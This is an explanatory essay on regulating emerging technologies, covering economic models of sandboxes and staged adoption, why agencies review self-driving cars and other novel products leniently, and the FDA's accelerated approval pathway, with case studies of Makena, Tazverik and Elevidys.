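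When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the damage is one to five times a sector's output and there is a 50% chance of getting stuck. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The formula implies that adoption should start after about 18 years in even the least dangerous sector at 2.6%, but after only about nine at 3.8%, because the new technology then overtakes the old one sooner.

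These figures depend heavily on guesses about the risk and on the assumption that society learns nothing extra from early use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Their assumption fits a small country better than most, because it can often wait and learn from what happens elsewhere, but if every country waits, there may be nothing to learn from.

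In this model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a tax that differs by sector. Another is a kind of sandbox in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. The sandbox limits which sectors can use the technology, rather than how many people can use it.

### Sandboxes when the firm knows more than the regulator

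A firm usually learns about its product before the regulator does, and the regulator may not know what the firm will learn or how quickly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that does best when this learning goes as badly as possible for the regulator. They assume that development or deployment cannot be reversed, and that a firm with the same beliefs as the regulator always wants to go at least as far.

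Their answer is a fixed fee, no further tax as the firm expands, and a hard limit on how far it may go. Let *U*(*l*) be the firm's expected payoff from reaching level *l* on the initial evidence, and *V*(*l*) the regulator's. The limit *L\** is the level that maximises

[*U*(*l*) − *U*(0)] + *V*(*l*)

and the fee is *U*(*L\**) − *U*(0), the firm's whole expected gain from going that far. Since there is no extra tax on expansion, a firm that gets bad news and stops early does so when the regulator would also want it to stop. The hard limit is there for firms that get mildly good news and want to continue.

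Koh and Sanguanmoo call this second situation "weak optimism". Suppose the firm in the earlier example bears only half the harm from a bad product, or 2 per user-month rather than 4. The firm would release the product if the chance of its being good were above 67%, whereas release benefits society only above 80%. If the chance is 60% and no test exists, the firm keeps the product off the market. Now give the firm a test that catches 36% of harmful products. When the test finds nothing, the chance that the product is good rises to 70% and the firm releases it, although users lose 0.5 a month on average. The limited information from the test has made things worse. Koh and Sanguanmoo make this point against the view, which they attribute to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe.

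In the 2025 version of the paper, the regulator loosens the limit when its own information improves and tightens it when that information gets worse. The firm's confidence is not enough to justify loosening it, because a firm with weak optimism is also confident. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox test, then uses the test results to decide on public release or withdrawal. They find that taxes alone are not enough, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks.

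These results support the limits in a sandbox more than the lighter rules that usually come with it. A decade after Britain's financial regulator introduced the usual combination of relaxed rules and regulatory guidance, Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little evidence that it is good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes help the firms that take part, but they don't show whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. The hard limit is the best response to the worst case, but the losses in that case could still be large.

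### What a cap on users cannot limit

In the worked example, all the harm falls on users and stops when they stop using the product. A cap works well under those assumptions, but less well when the harm falls on other people or continues after use stops.

Some harm to outsiders grows in proportion to use. Refrigerators containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) kept their owners' food cold while the gas damaged the ozone layer for everyone. A cap on the number of refrigerators would have limited the damage. But a pilot with 1,000 households would probably have found nothing wrong, however long it ran, and the regulator might then have lifted the cap. The owners were fine, and the effect of 1,000 refrigerators on the ozone layer was too small to measure.

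Other harms spread by themselves. Suppose the product is a microbe that kills weeds, and the pilot covers 1,000 gardens. If the microbe is the harmful kind, there is a 1% chance that it escapes during the pilot and destroys crops worth 1.5 billion units. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.01 × 1.5 billion = 4.5 million, more than the pilot was worth. Cutting the pilot to 100 gardens might reduce the chance of an escape, but not the damage if one happened.

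Lasting harm to users is easier to limit because the cap limits how many users suffer, though not how much or for how long each one suffers. If each of the 1,000 pilot users of a harmful product went on losing 4 units a month for 40 years, the expected loss would be 576,000 units. That is far more than 3,000, but the pilot would still be worthwhile.

Withdrawing a product may not limit the harm when its release has changed what other people can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Even if a firm withdraws a product from its 1,000 users, anyone who copied the design will still have it. Institutional changes can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools that adopt language models may be unable to go back, even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Ottaviani and Wickelgren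 (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study the same problem with company mergers, where the regulator learns more only after the merger has happened and undoing it is costly.

Regulators can sometimes set limits closer to the source of the harm. They might require the microbe to be kept in sealed greenhouses rather than reduce the number of gardens that use it. For a financial product, they might limit trading, as in a Securities and Exchange Commission exemption. For extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends specifying the possible extreme outcomes and planning for them in advance, although it favours learning and adjustment as the default for new technologies.

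## Why agencies and legislatures lighten review for new products

The argument for releasing products early to learn from their use holds only if someone collects the evidence. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the US government "made few demands in return" when it exempted thousands of self-driving vehicles from existing safety laws. A wish to learn does little to explain such leniency. Other explanations include the rules agencies inherit, the skills of their staff, the mistakes they fear, the firms their governments want to attract, and the product descriptions they accept.

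### Rules written for older products

An agency may review a new product lightly because its rules were written for other kinds of products. If so, a new product that fits the existing categories should get an ordinary review, and the leniency toward products that don't fit should end once the rules cover them.

*Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study published by George Washington University, compares gene therapies with self-driving vehicles. Gene therapies fit the FDA's existing procedure for experimental drugs, which developers must go through before they can treat anyone in a trial. Self-driving vehicles fit existing rules badly because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles while the states license drivers, and software that drives a car falls under both headings. As this explanation predicts, self-driving vehicles received lighter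 review than gene therapies.

But a poor fit doesn't explain why leniency lasts. The European Union had to deal with the same vehicles and adopted a binding regulation in 2022, while the United States has relied since 2016 on what Posch (2023) calls "perpetual guidance" in *More than Mere Deadweight*.

A poor fit can also slow a product down. Peter Marks, when he ran the FDA centre that reviews gene therapies, said that the usual process of drug development did not suit them well (RAPS's *Marks calls for new gene therapy development paradigm* reports his proposals). He also thought the lack of a "playbook" for consistent manufacturing reviews was holding them back, according to Citeline's *Top US FDA Official Says New 'Playbook' Needed For CMC Reviews*. Gene therapies may therefore fit less readily than the George Washington study suggests. Confusion about the rules hurts the developer of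 a gene therapy, which stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but helps the maker of a driving feature, which can go on sale even if no standard covers it.

If existing rules suit a new product poorly, an agency can also change the timing of its review. The law professor Cortez describes one such case in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*. After more than a decade of complaints that its device rules were too rigid for digital products, the FDA began experiments that shift scrutiny from before sale to after it, and from products to their makers.

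### Reviewers' skills

Reviewers who don't understand a product might let it through because they don't know what to ask. If so, we would expect the agencies with the least expertise to be the most lenient.

*Regulatory Capacity* examined whether regulators build expertise in the ways that competitive private firms do. For gene therapy, it looked at the experience of regulators and developers when developers applied to start human trials and during the trials themselves. Across its two cases, it found that agencies used several strategies to base their decisions on "relevant, and even ample, expertise". They also spent resources helping people outside the agency understand and use new knowledge, which the study calls "convening" and "seeding". This is good evidence against the idea that regulators simply can't keep up with new technology. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because a well-informed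 reviewer could be either stricter or more willing to approve.

*Public Sector Technical Capacity* (Keller and Taymor, 2019), an earlier paper on gene editing at the FDA, uses the agency as a "best-case" example because Congress has supported and empowered it more than most agencies.

Even the FDA is short of capacity, which seems to delay approvals. It aimed to approve 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year by 2025, but *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (2024) counts five approvals as of 2023 and reports that the surge in applications required more organisational support. Some of the missing therapies may just have failed in trials. The NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology, evidently saw more than one remedy, since its *Opportunities to Modernize Medical Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) recommends both rebuilding the FDA's internal policy capacity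 and setting up a regulatory sandbox.

Reviewers who lack expertise are more likely to be lenient when they have to depend on the firm for information. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. A reviewer without independent expertise has to rely on what they report.

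### Which mistakes people can see

Officials get blamed for harm that people can see. They are therefore likely to be cautious when a wrong approval would have identifiable victims, and hasty when a delay would have them.

The FDA's advisers could back Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disabling genetic disease, on preliminary evidence or make sick children wait for more trials. They backed it by 8 votes to 6, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Eyes New Strategies to Spur Gene Therapy Development*. The close vote suggests that visible patients create pressure to approve a treatment but don't determine the decision.

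With cars, the victims of delay are harder to see. In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software, hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a journalist to "do the math" and claimed that if everyone had Autopilot, it would save about half of the million or more people who die on the world's roads each year. Stilgoe objects in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that people also reasonably care about who controls a risk and whether it is fair. Musk's estimate was also uncertain. A Toyota executive thought reasonable reassurance about safety would take a trillion miles of testing.

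The death in Florida led two federal agencies to investigate, which ordinary road deaths seldom do. But NHTSA mainly recommended that drivers read the manual and learn the system's limits. The death's visibility can explain why officials paid attention, but it didn't make them strict in this case.

Officials can also avoid blame by handing the decision to someone else. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped regulate genetically modified crops in Britain in the 1990s. John Berringer, who had chaired the government's advisory committee on their release, said ministers wanted a system that "relieved them of having to make decisions". His committee assessed one crop at a time. He said it could easily approve a single insect-resistant crop, but nobody had a way to add up the effects if every farmer grew one. Julie Hill, another member, recalled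 that the committee put so many conditions on field trials that the trials revealed nothing about commercial planting, so moving from trials to commercial planting took "an almost impossible leap".

Novelty itself may also make people cautious. Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* describes a *Nature* study that found that the more novel an idea is, the more people disagree about its value, and that others take this disagreement as a sign of risk. That would help explain the harsh treatment of new technologies that Marchant describes.

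### Competition for firms

A government might relax its rules to attract or keep firms. If so, this would happen most in industries that can easily move, and governments would relax their rules when a rival does.

Competition between jurisdictions gives regulators a motive to lighten review. Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* reports that regulators tried to talk more openly with cryptocurrency and blockchain firms because they knew that being ahead could benefit London, New York or Dubai. New rules can also lead firms to leave. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article against laws aimed at particular technologies, cites the social network Bluesky, which stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to check users' ages.

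There is less evidence that competition lightens review. Regulators can talk to a firm without exempting it from any rules, and Europe didn't match American leniency on self-driving cars. Governments can also compete by making review faster or clearer. Lord Willetts, who chairs Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office, wants regulators to assess a product at the same time because assessing it one after another can cost a start-up a year's revenue, according to King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth*. His proposal would shorten the wait without removing any checks. The foreword to a report by Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council argues that regulation can give investors the confidence to back a product early. If that's right, a country could attract firms by regulating sooner.

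### The novelty trap

The firm is usually the first to describe its product. Steve Rayner, an Oxford professor who studied science and society, described a "novelty trap" in which promoters call a technology revolutionary to win support and investment while assuring regulators that it is a small step from what already exists. The firm may face heavier review if regulators believe its advertising, and investors may lose interest if they believe what it tells regulators.

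Contrasting descriptions of a product, one ambitious and one modest, can explain lighter review only if the firm gives both and regulators accept the modest one. Stilgoe finds both descriptions in Tesla's case. In late 2016, the company announced cars with "full self-driving hardware", and a technology reporter had already called its self-steering "a giant leap toward full autonomy". When regulators asked questions, Tesla described its innovations as "baby steps".

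After the Florida crash, NHTSA divided Autopilot into lane centring, emergency braking and cruise control that adjusts to traffic, each a modest addition to an ordinary car. It found that the braking system was designed for rear-end collisions and couldn't be expected to handle a truck crossing the car's path. The agency also considered whether drivers might misunderstand what the whole system could do, but was satisfied with Tesla's own research on this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, looked at how people used the whole system and concluded that its design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

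Nanotechnology was also described both as new and as nothing new. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues recall in *Nanotechnology* that its supporters promised a new era of prosperity. Yet The Economist reported that many governments thought it changed nothing for product safety. Britain's Royal Society had recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as entirely new substances.

The best comparison comes from research rather than products. In *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013) reflect on their own project, SPICE, which openly studied ways to cool the planet. The team planned to test a tethered balloon of a kind that could one day release particles into the stratosphere. Critics and scientists largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk, and university ethics committees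 approved it. The funders still postponed it, and the team eventually dropped it. Over a similar period, a project called E-PEACE ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation that was clearly relevant to geoengineering. Its team described it as climate science, and it avoided some of the attention SPICE received. The label probably mattered, but a patent application also made people suspicious of SPICE, and two projects are limited evidence.

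In all these cases, a product or project got lighter treatment because it seemed familiar. Device makers also have an incentive to present their products as familiar, since a "substantially equivalent" device gets an easier review. Calling a product new helps when a firm wants to escape an existing rule or argue that the problems of earlier technologies won't recur. Rayner thought claims of novelty stop people from learning from the past. A firm can use both arguments about one product, telling one agency that the old rules don't fit and another that no new ones are needed.

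### Whether to start with warnings

Some people defend waiting to regulate as a deliberate policy. In 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not "rush to regulate" AI because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, according to an academic in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010), a law review essay, argued that less developed technologies are harder to regulate and that agencies should probably regulate them less.

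Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, proposes a middle course between waiting and regulating, in which an agency uses warning letters or guidance to tell firms what it objects to without making a binding rule. Wu thinks such threats work best when the facts are unclear and changing, as with a new invention or business model, and are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Huddleston (2019), in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, agrees that informal policies have helped technologies that outdated rules might have stopped, but notes concerns about abuse. Brito (2014) is more hostile, arguing that agencies often use informal statements to avoid executive review and other forms of accountability, and that Wu is defending threats nobody can enforce.

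The Federal Communications Commission's early approach to the internet fits Wu's theory well. The commission issued threats while the technology was unfamiliar, then turned them into binding rules and soon enforced them. Cortez (2014), Wu's main critic, gives this account in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* and contrasts it with the FDA's treatment of computerised medical devices. About 25 years earlier, the FDA had also started with informal warnings, but it kept relying on them through a revolution in computing, until they were outdated and counterproductive.

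Cortez concludes that regulation that starts out flexible can become permanently weak. He argues that agencies rarely change course until a tragedy or other massive failure forces them to, as the sulfanilamide deaths did in 1937. He would let agencies use threats briefly, as a first step towards binding law, and experiment with timing rules if they fear acting too soon.

Cortez's two cases show a practical weakness in Wu's advice. An agency has to notice that the uncertainty has passed, and nothing forces it to. The cases don't refute Wu, who never defended threats in mature industries. American guidance on self-driving cars looks like another example of what Cortez feared, but Posch disagrees and considers both it and the European regulation useful constraints on the industry.

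### Permission by default, or the same law for everyone

Thierer (2020) argues in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* that anyone who wants to slow a technology should have to prove that its harms are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Otherwise, he argues, people should be free to try it, because societies adapt by trial and error and can reject what they dislike. Google began selling its Glass smart glasses in 2013 and stopped selling them to ordinary consumers within two years. Thierer attributes much of this to a public backlash over privacy, though he acknowledges that the $1,500 price may also have put people off.

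Autopilot is a harder test because Tesla's customers couldn't see what their cars would fail to detect, whereas anyone could see what was objectionable about a stranger wearing a camera. The driver in Florida had used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes of a 40-minute journey, with his hands off the wheel for nearly all of that time.

Trial and error did work to some extent. Within months, Tesla changed the software to rely more on radar, to make drivers touch the wheel more often, and to lock out inattentive drivers for the rest of the trip. Few regulators could have acted as quickly. But the NTSB thought that requiring more frequent touches was not enough, and one of its staff said Tesla had done little to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Investigators could tell from the car's data that it had not detected the truck, but not why. To meet Thierer's burden of proof before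 the crash, critics would have needed evidence that only Tesla could collect.

Dickinson also wants less new regulation, but he would still apply the general laws on injury compensation, contracts and crime to new products as well as old ones, with judges adapting those laws case by case. Like Marchant's principle of non-discrimination, this approach would neither exempt nor penalize a product for being new. Dickinson sees a recurring pattern of wonder, fear and hasty legislation. The Catholic Church, for example, called printing a "divine art" before coming to fear it. He also argues that established firms shape the new laws, that legislators cannot know enough to write them well, and that agencies find rules so slow to update that they resort to guidance, which makes them less accountable.

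The history of the car gives Dickinson's argument some support. When an electric taxi killed Henry Bliss in New York in 1899, the first such death in the United States, prosecutors could charge the driver with manslaughter without any new law, though a court acquitted him. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recounts how the car industry persuaded cities in the 1920s to reorganise their streets around cars, and people who broke the new rules became "jaywalkers". Dickinson warns about this kind of influence over special rules.

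But prosecuting drivers one at a time didn't stop deaths from rising to more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s. They then fell until the end of the century, as technology improved and safety campaigners pressured politicians. General law also works best when the cause of an injury is obvious, as it was for Bliss. When it isn't, Wagner argues, ignorance protects the firm in court.

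## Provisional approval of medicines

In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients live longer or feel better. The company sells the drug while it runs the trial meant to find out. Accelerated approval has existed for more than thirty years, so researchers can check how often companies produced the missing evidence and what the FDA did when the results were unfavorable.

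### From application to outcome

A company seeking regular approval of a drug for advanced cancer normally has to show an effect on a clinical endpoint, meaning how patients feel, function or survive. This can take years. For accelerated approval, the company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as how often tumours shrink that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If not, the agency can withdraw the approval. Many drugs have several approved uses, or indications, and the FDA decides on each one separately.

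Medicines often receive provisional approval on limited evidence. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to full approval. In 86 of them, the main trial mainly measured whether tumours responded. Seventy of the trials had no comparison group, and the median trial had 143 patients.

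Some surrogates are good enough for regular approval. Lowering LDL cholesterol, for example, reliably predicts fewer heart problems, so the FDA doesn't ask for a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), explain that a valid surrogate must both correlate with the outcome and predict how the outcome changes after treatment. The FDA grants accelerated approval based on surrogates that have not passed the second test.

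The law allows this leniency because patients need treatment and the real outcome is slow to appear. The disease must be serious, and existing treatments must be few or inadequate. The drug does not have to be new. Of the 102 indications, 41 were additional uses for drugs that already had an approval. New drugs do not qualify automatically either; Spinraza, the first treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, went through regular approval.

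Novelty matters more in the choice of surrogate. When a disease is rare or poorly understood, nobody may have had the chance to check which early measures predict the outcome, so the FDA may have to accept a weaker measure. In 2016, it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which patients lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin at 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but patients in the trials had less than 1%. The drug's maker, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirming a benefit and was still selling the drug in 2026.

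### How surrogates mislead

A treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the disease. Companies have run large trials of eight antibodies that clear amyloid plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the antibodies cleared plaque well, but only two showed any sign of slowing cognitive decline. Scientists still disagree about how much the plaque contributes to that decline.

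A treatment can also do enough harm to cancel out its benefit. The FDA approved Avastin for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's growth. Four confirmatory trials then failed to show a benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment. Surrogates predict benefits but not side effects, so a confirmatory trial that measures survival may be the first to show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

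The approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, was a different kind of failure. By 2021, its maker, Biogen, had trial results on patients' cognition, and the FDA's advisers had voted against regular approval. The agency then granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared plaque from the brain, and three advisers resigned. Accelerated approval is meant for cases where evidence about the real outcome would take too long to collect, but here that evidence existed and was unconvincing.

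### What happened to the drugs

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications, each with more than five years to confirm a benefit. Tibau and colleagues included all 166 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022, even those that never converted to regular approval. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how many people used drugs for 90 indications through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

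| Study | Accelerated approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |

The results are similar partly because the samples overlap. They also overstate the route's success, because conversion does not mean that patients lived longer or better. Liu and colleagues found that drugs had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial for only 20 of 46 indications (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29. Among all 48 conversions of drugs approved since 2013, the agency relied on survival in 19 and on delayed cancer growth in 21. It converted one approval despite a failed confirmatory trial.

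According to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), Cliff worries that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts a drug to regular approval, because the agency then finds it harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

The 43% figure may understate the benefits because seven of the 46 indications still had unfinished trials. Many cancer trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their disease worsens, which hides some of the gain in survival. But some of the 20 improvements may have been too small to matter to patients.

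Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients received one of the 90 treatments early. About 17% of them, or 30,374 people, took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew, and in 2020 the share was 26%. Overall, early access added about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months per patient. But three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer produced 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 produced none and four shortened patients' lives.

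Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable. Uses that the FDA later withdrew accounted for $2.9 billion, while $11.9 billion went to uses with no survival benefit. Most of the $11.9 billion therefore paid for uses that the agency had converted to full approval or left in place.

The timing of decisions also worked against patients. Breast cancer indications that improved survival stayed provisional for 16 months on average, compared with 36 months for those that did not. Relatively few people therefore benefited from early access to a good drug, because regular approval soon followed, while the less useful drugs had longer to reach patients. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained only 1,648 years of life in total, at a cost of $7.4 billion.

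These estimates assume that a drug with no survival data did not extend life, which is probably too harsh. Another study, cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, estimated that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients, or about three and a half months each on average.

Tibau and colleagues found a similar difference across cancers. Conversion took a median of 2.2 years for drugs that improved survival and 3.7 years for the rest. Large benefits show up sooner in a trial, which would explain some of the difference. But a company that expects a disappointing result has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug in the meantime.

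### Makena

Makena was a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone, for pregnant women who had given birth too early before. The hormone was not new; Bristol Myers had sold it until the late 1990s, according to BioPharma Dive. In 2003, a government-run trial of 463 women found that it reduced births before 37 weeks by about a third. The trial was too limited to show whether the babies were healthier, but premature birth is dangerous and doctors had little else to offer. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 and required a larger trial.

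That trial finished three years late, after the drug had changed owners. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, gives the results for 1,708 women in nine countries:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Combined measure of harm to newborns | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The results came out in 2019, and the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, where the advisers favoured withdrawal by 14 to 1. Covis Pharma, which had bought the previous owner, pointed to a combined analysis of several trials that suggested fewer very early births among high-risk women, and it wanted to keep Makena on the market for a narrower group. In March 2023, the company offered to withdraw it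 but asked for time to use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April.

Makena had been on sale for twelve years, about four of them after the failed trial. Its possible side effects included blood clots and depression. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent nearly $700 million on it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. Avastin had lost only its approval for breast cancer in 2011.

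Doctors often respond to failed trials faster than the FDA does. Parikh and colleagues studied 4,342 patients with five types of cancer and found that 26% of new treatments used drugs that later lost their FDA approval for that cancer. RAPS reports a median of 46 months between approval and withdrawal. Doctors chose these drugs for 35.5% of new treatments before a failed trial was published and 15.7% afterwards. Publishing the results therefore protected many patients before the FDA acted, but many others still received the drugs.

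### Tazverik

The FDA approved Tazverik in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, because tumours responded to it. The agency already knew that the drug could cause new blood cancers, which had appeared in 1.7% of patients. In the confirmatory trial for lymphoma, according to the FDA, nobody in the control group developed a new blood cancer, but 18 of the 318 patients who took Tazverik (5.7%) did, and three of them died.

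An independent committee monitoring the trial advised all the patients taking Tazverik to stop. On 9 March 2026, three days after the date of those figures, Ipsen (2026) announced that it was immediately withdrawing the drug for both cancers.

The withdrawal was far quicker than Makena's because the maker cooperated and the harm was clear. The confirmatory trial was essential because doctors who saw new blood cancers one at a time, in people who already had cancer, might have attributed them to chance. The trial's control group made the pattern obvious. Even so, it took about six years from the first approval to find a risk more than three times the original estimate.

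The trial tested Tazverik together with two other drugs, so it did not directly measure the risk for sarcoma patients who took Tazverik alone. These patients still lost access to the drug, although its benefits might have outweighed its risks for some of them.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

Confirmatory trials were often late. In 2022, a federal inspector general found that 35 of the 104 applications with unfinished trials had missed a planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on those drugs between 2018 and 2021, according to Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022). The confirmatory trial for Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009, is not due to finish until 2030. The trial had not started when the FDA approved the drug, and once doctors could prescribe Folotyn, patients had less reason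 to join a study in which they might not get it.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval" or within a set time afterwards (FDA Law Blog, 2025). The agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. Companies must report their progress every six months rather than every year. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress and has begun to enrol patients.

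Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the eleven novel drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or finished when they were approved. That is a modest improvement on the 79% of converted cancer indications in Tibau and colleagues' study. In that study, conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports averages of 3 and 4.9 years from the FDA's cancer data. Companies with promising drugs or more money may start sooner, so forcing other companies to start earlier may save less time than these figures suggest.

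In the only contested case under the faster withdrawal procedure, the FDA withdrew approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. The agency has also withdrawn more cancer indications, 25 since 2021 compared with six between 1999 and 2021, but that increase began before the new law.

It is too early to know whether the law has shortened the whole process, since conversion typically takes about three years. Studies disagree about the earlier trend. Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while an analysis in Kaltenboeck and colleagues' paper found that it fell from 4.3 years before 2014 to 2.3 years since. If that analysis groups drugs by approval date, its recent figure leaves out slow drugs that have not converted yet. Both found that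 withdrawals had become much faster.

The law also allows the FDA to be lenient. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, failed its confirmatory trial. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results on some secondary measures appeared better, and families said these measures mattered to them. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, then let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

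The FDA has been stricter with some other drugs. In September 2026, it withdrew Zepzelca's approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer because a trial had failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026). The same month, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo stopped seeking accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, 2026).

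### Patients, companies and their critics

People with a fatal disease may die before better evidence arrives. Accelerated approval gave patients earlier access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Patients interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues accepted that some drugs would fail, but wanted companies and the FDA to be open about the uncertainty. One said that a late confirmatory trial can feel "like a broken promise".

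Companies add that early sales pay for research that might otherwise not happen, especially at small firms working on rare diseases. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The FDA first declined to review the drug, later rejected it, and then granted it accelerated approval in September 2025. Stealth had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. A strict rule that trials must start before approval could have made that impossible. In Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval*, some patient advocates and companies also object that firms might have to spend heavily on a trial before they know whether the FDA will accept their surrogate.

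Critics reply that patients cannot make an informed choice if nobody tells them what evidence is missing. Doctors often don't know that a drug's approval is provisional, or don't mention it. Insurers suspect some companies of delaying unfavorable results, since a drug that doesn't work can earn a lot before its trial ends. This resembles Wagner's argument about untested chemicals, except that here the law requires the test. Manufacturers accept that the incentive exists but say the vast majority of companies act in good faith.

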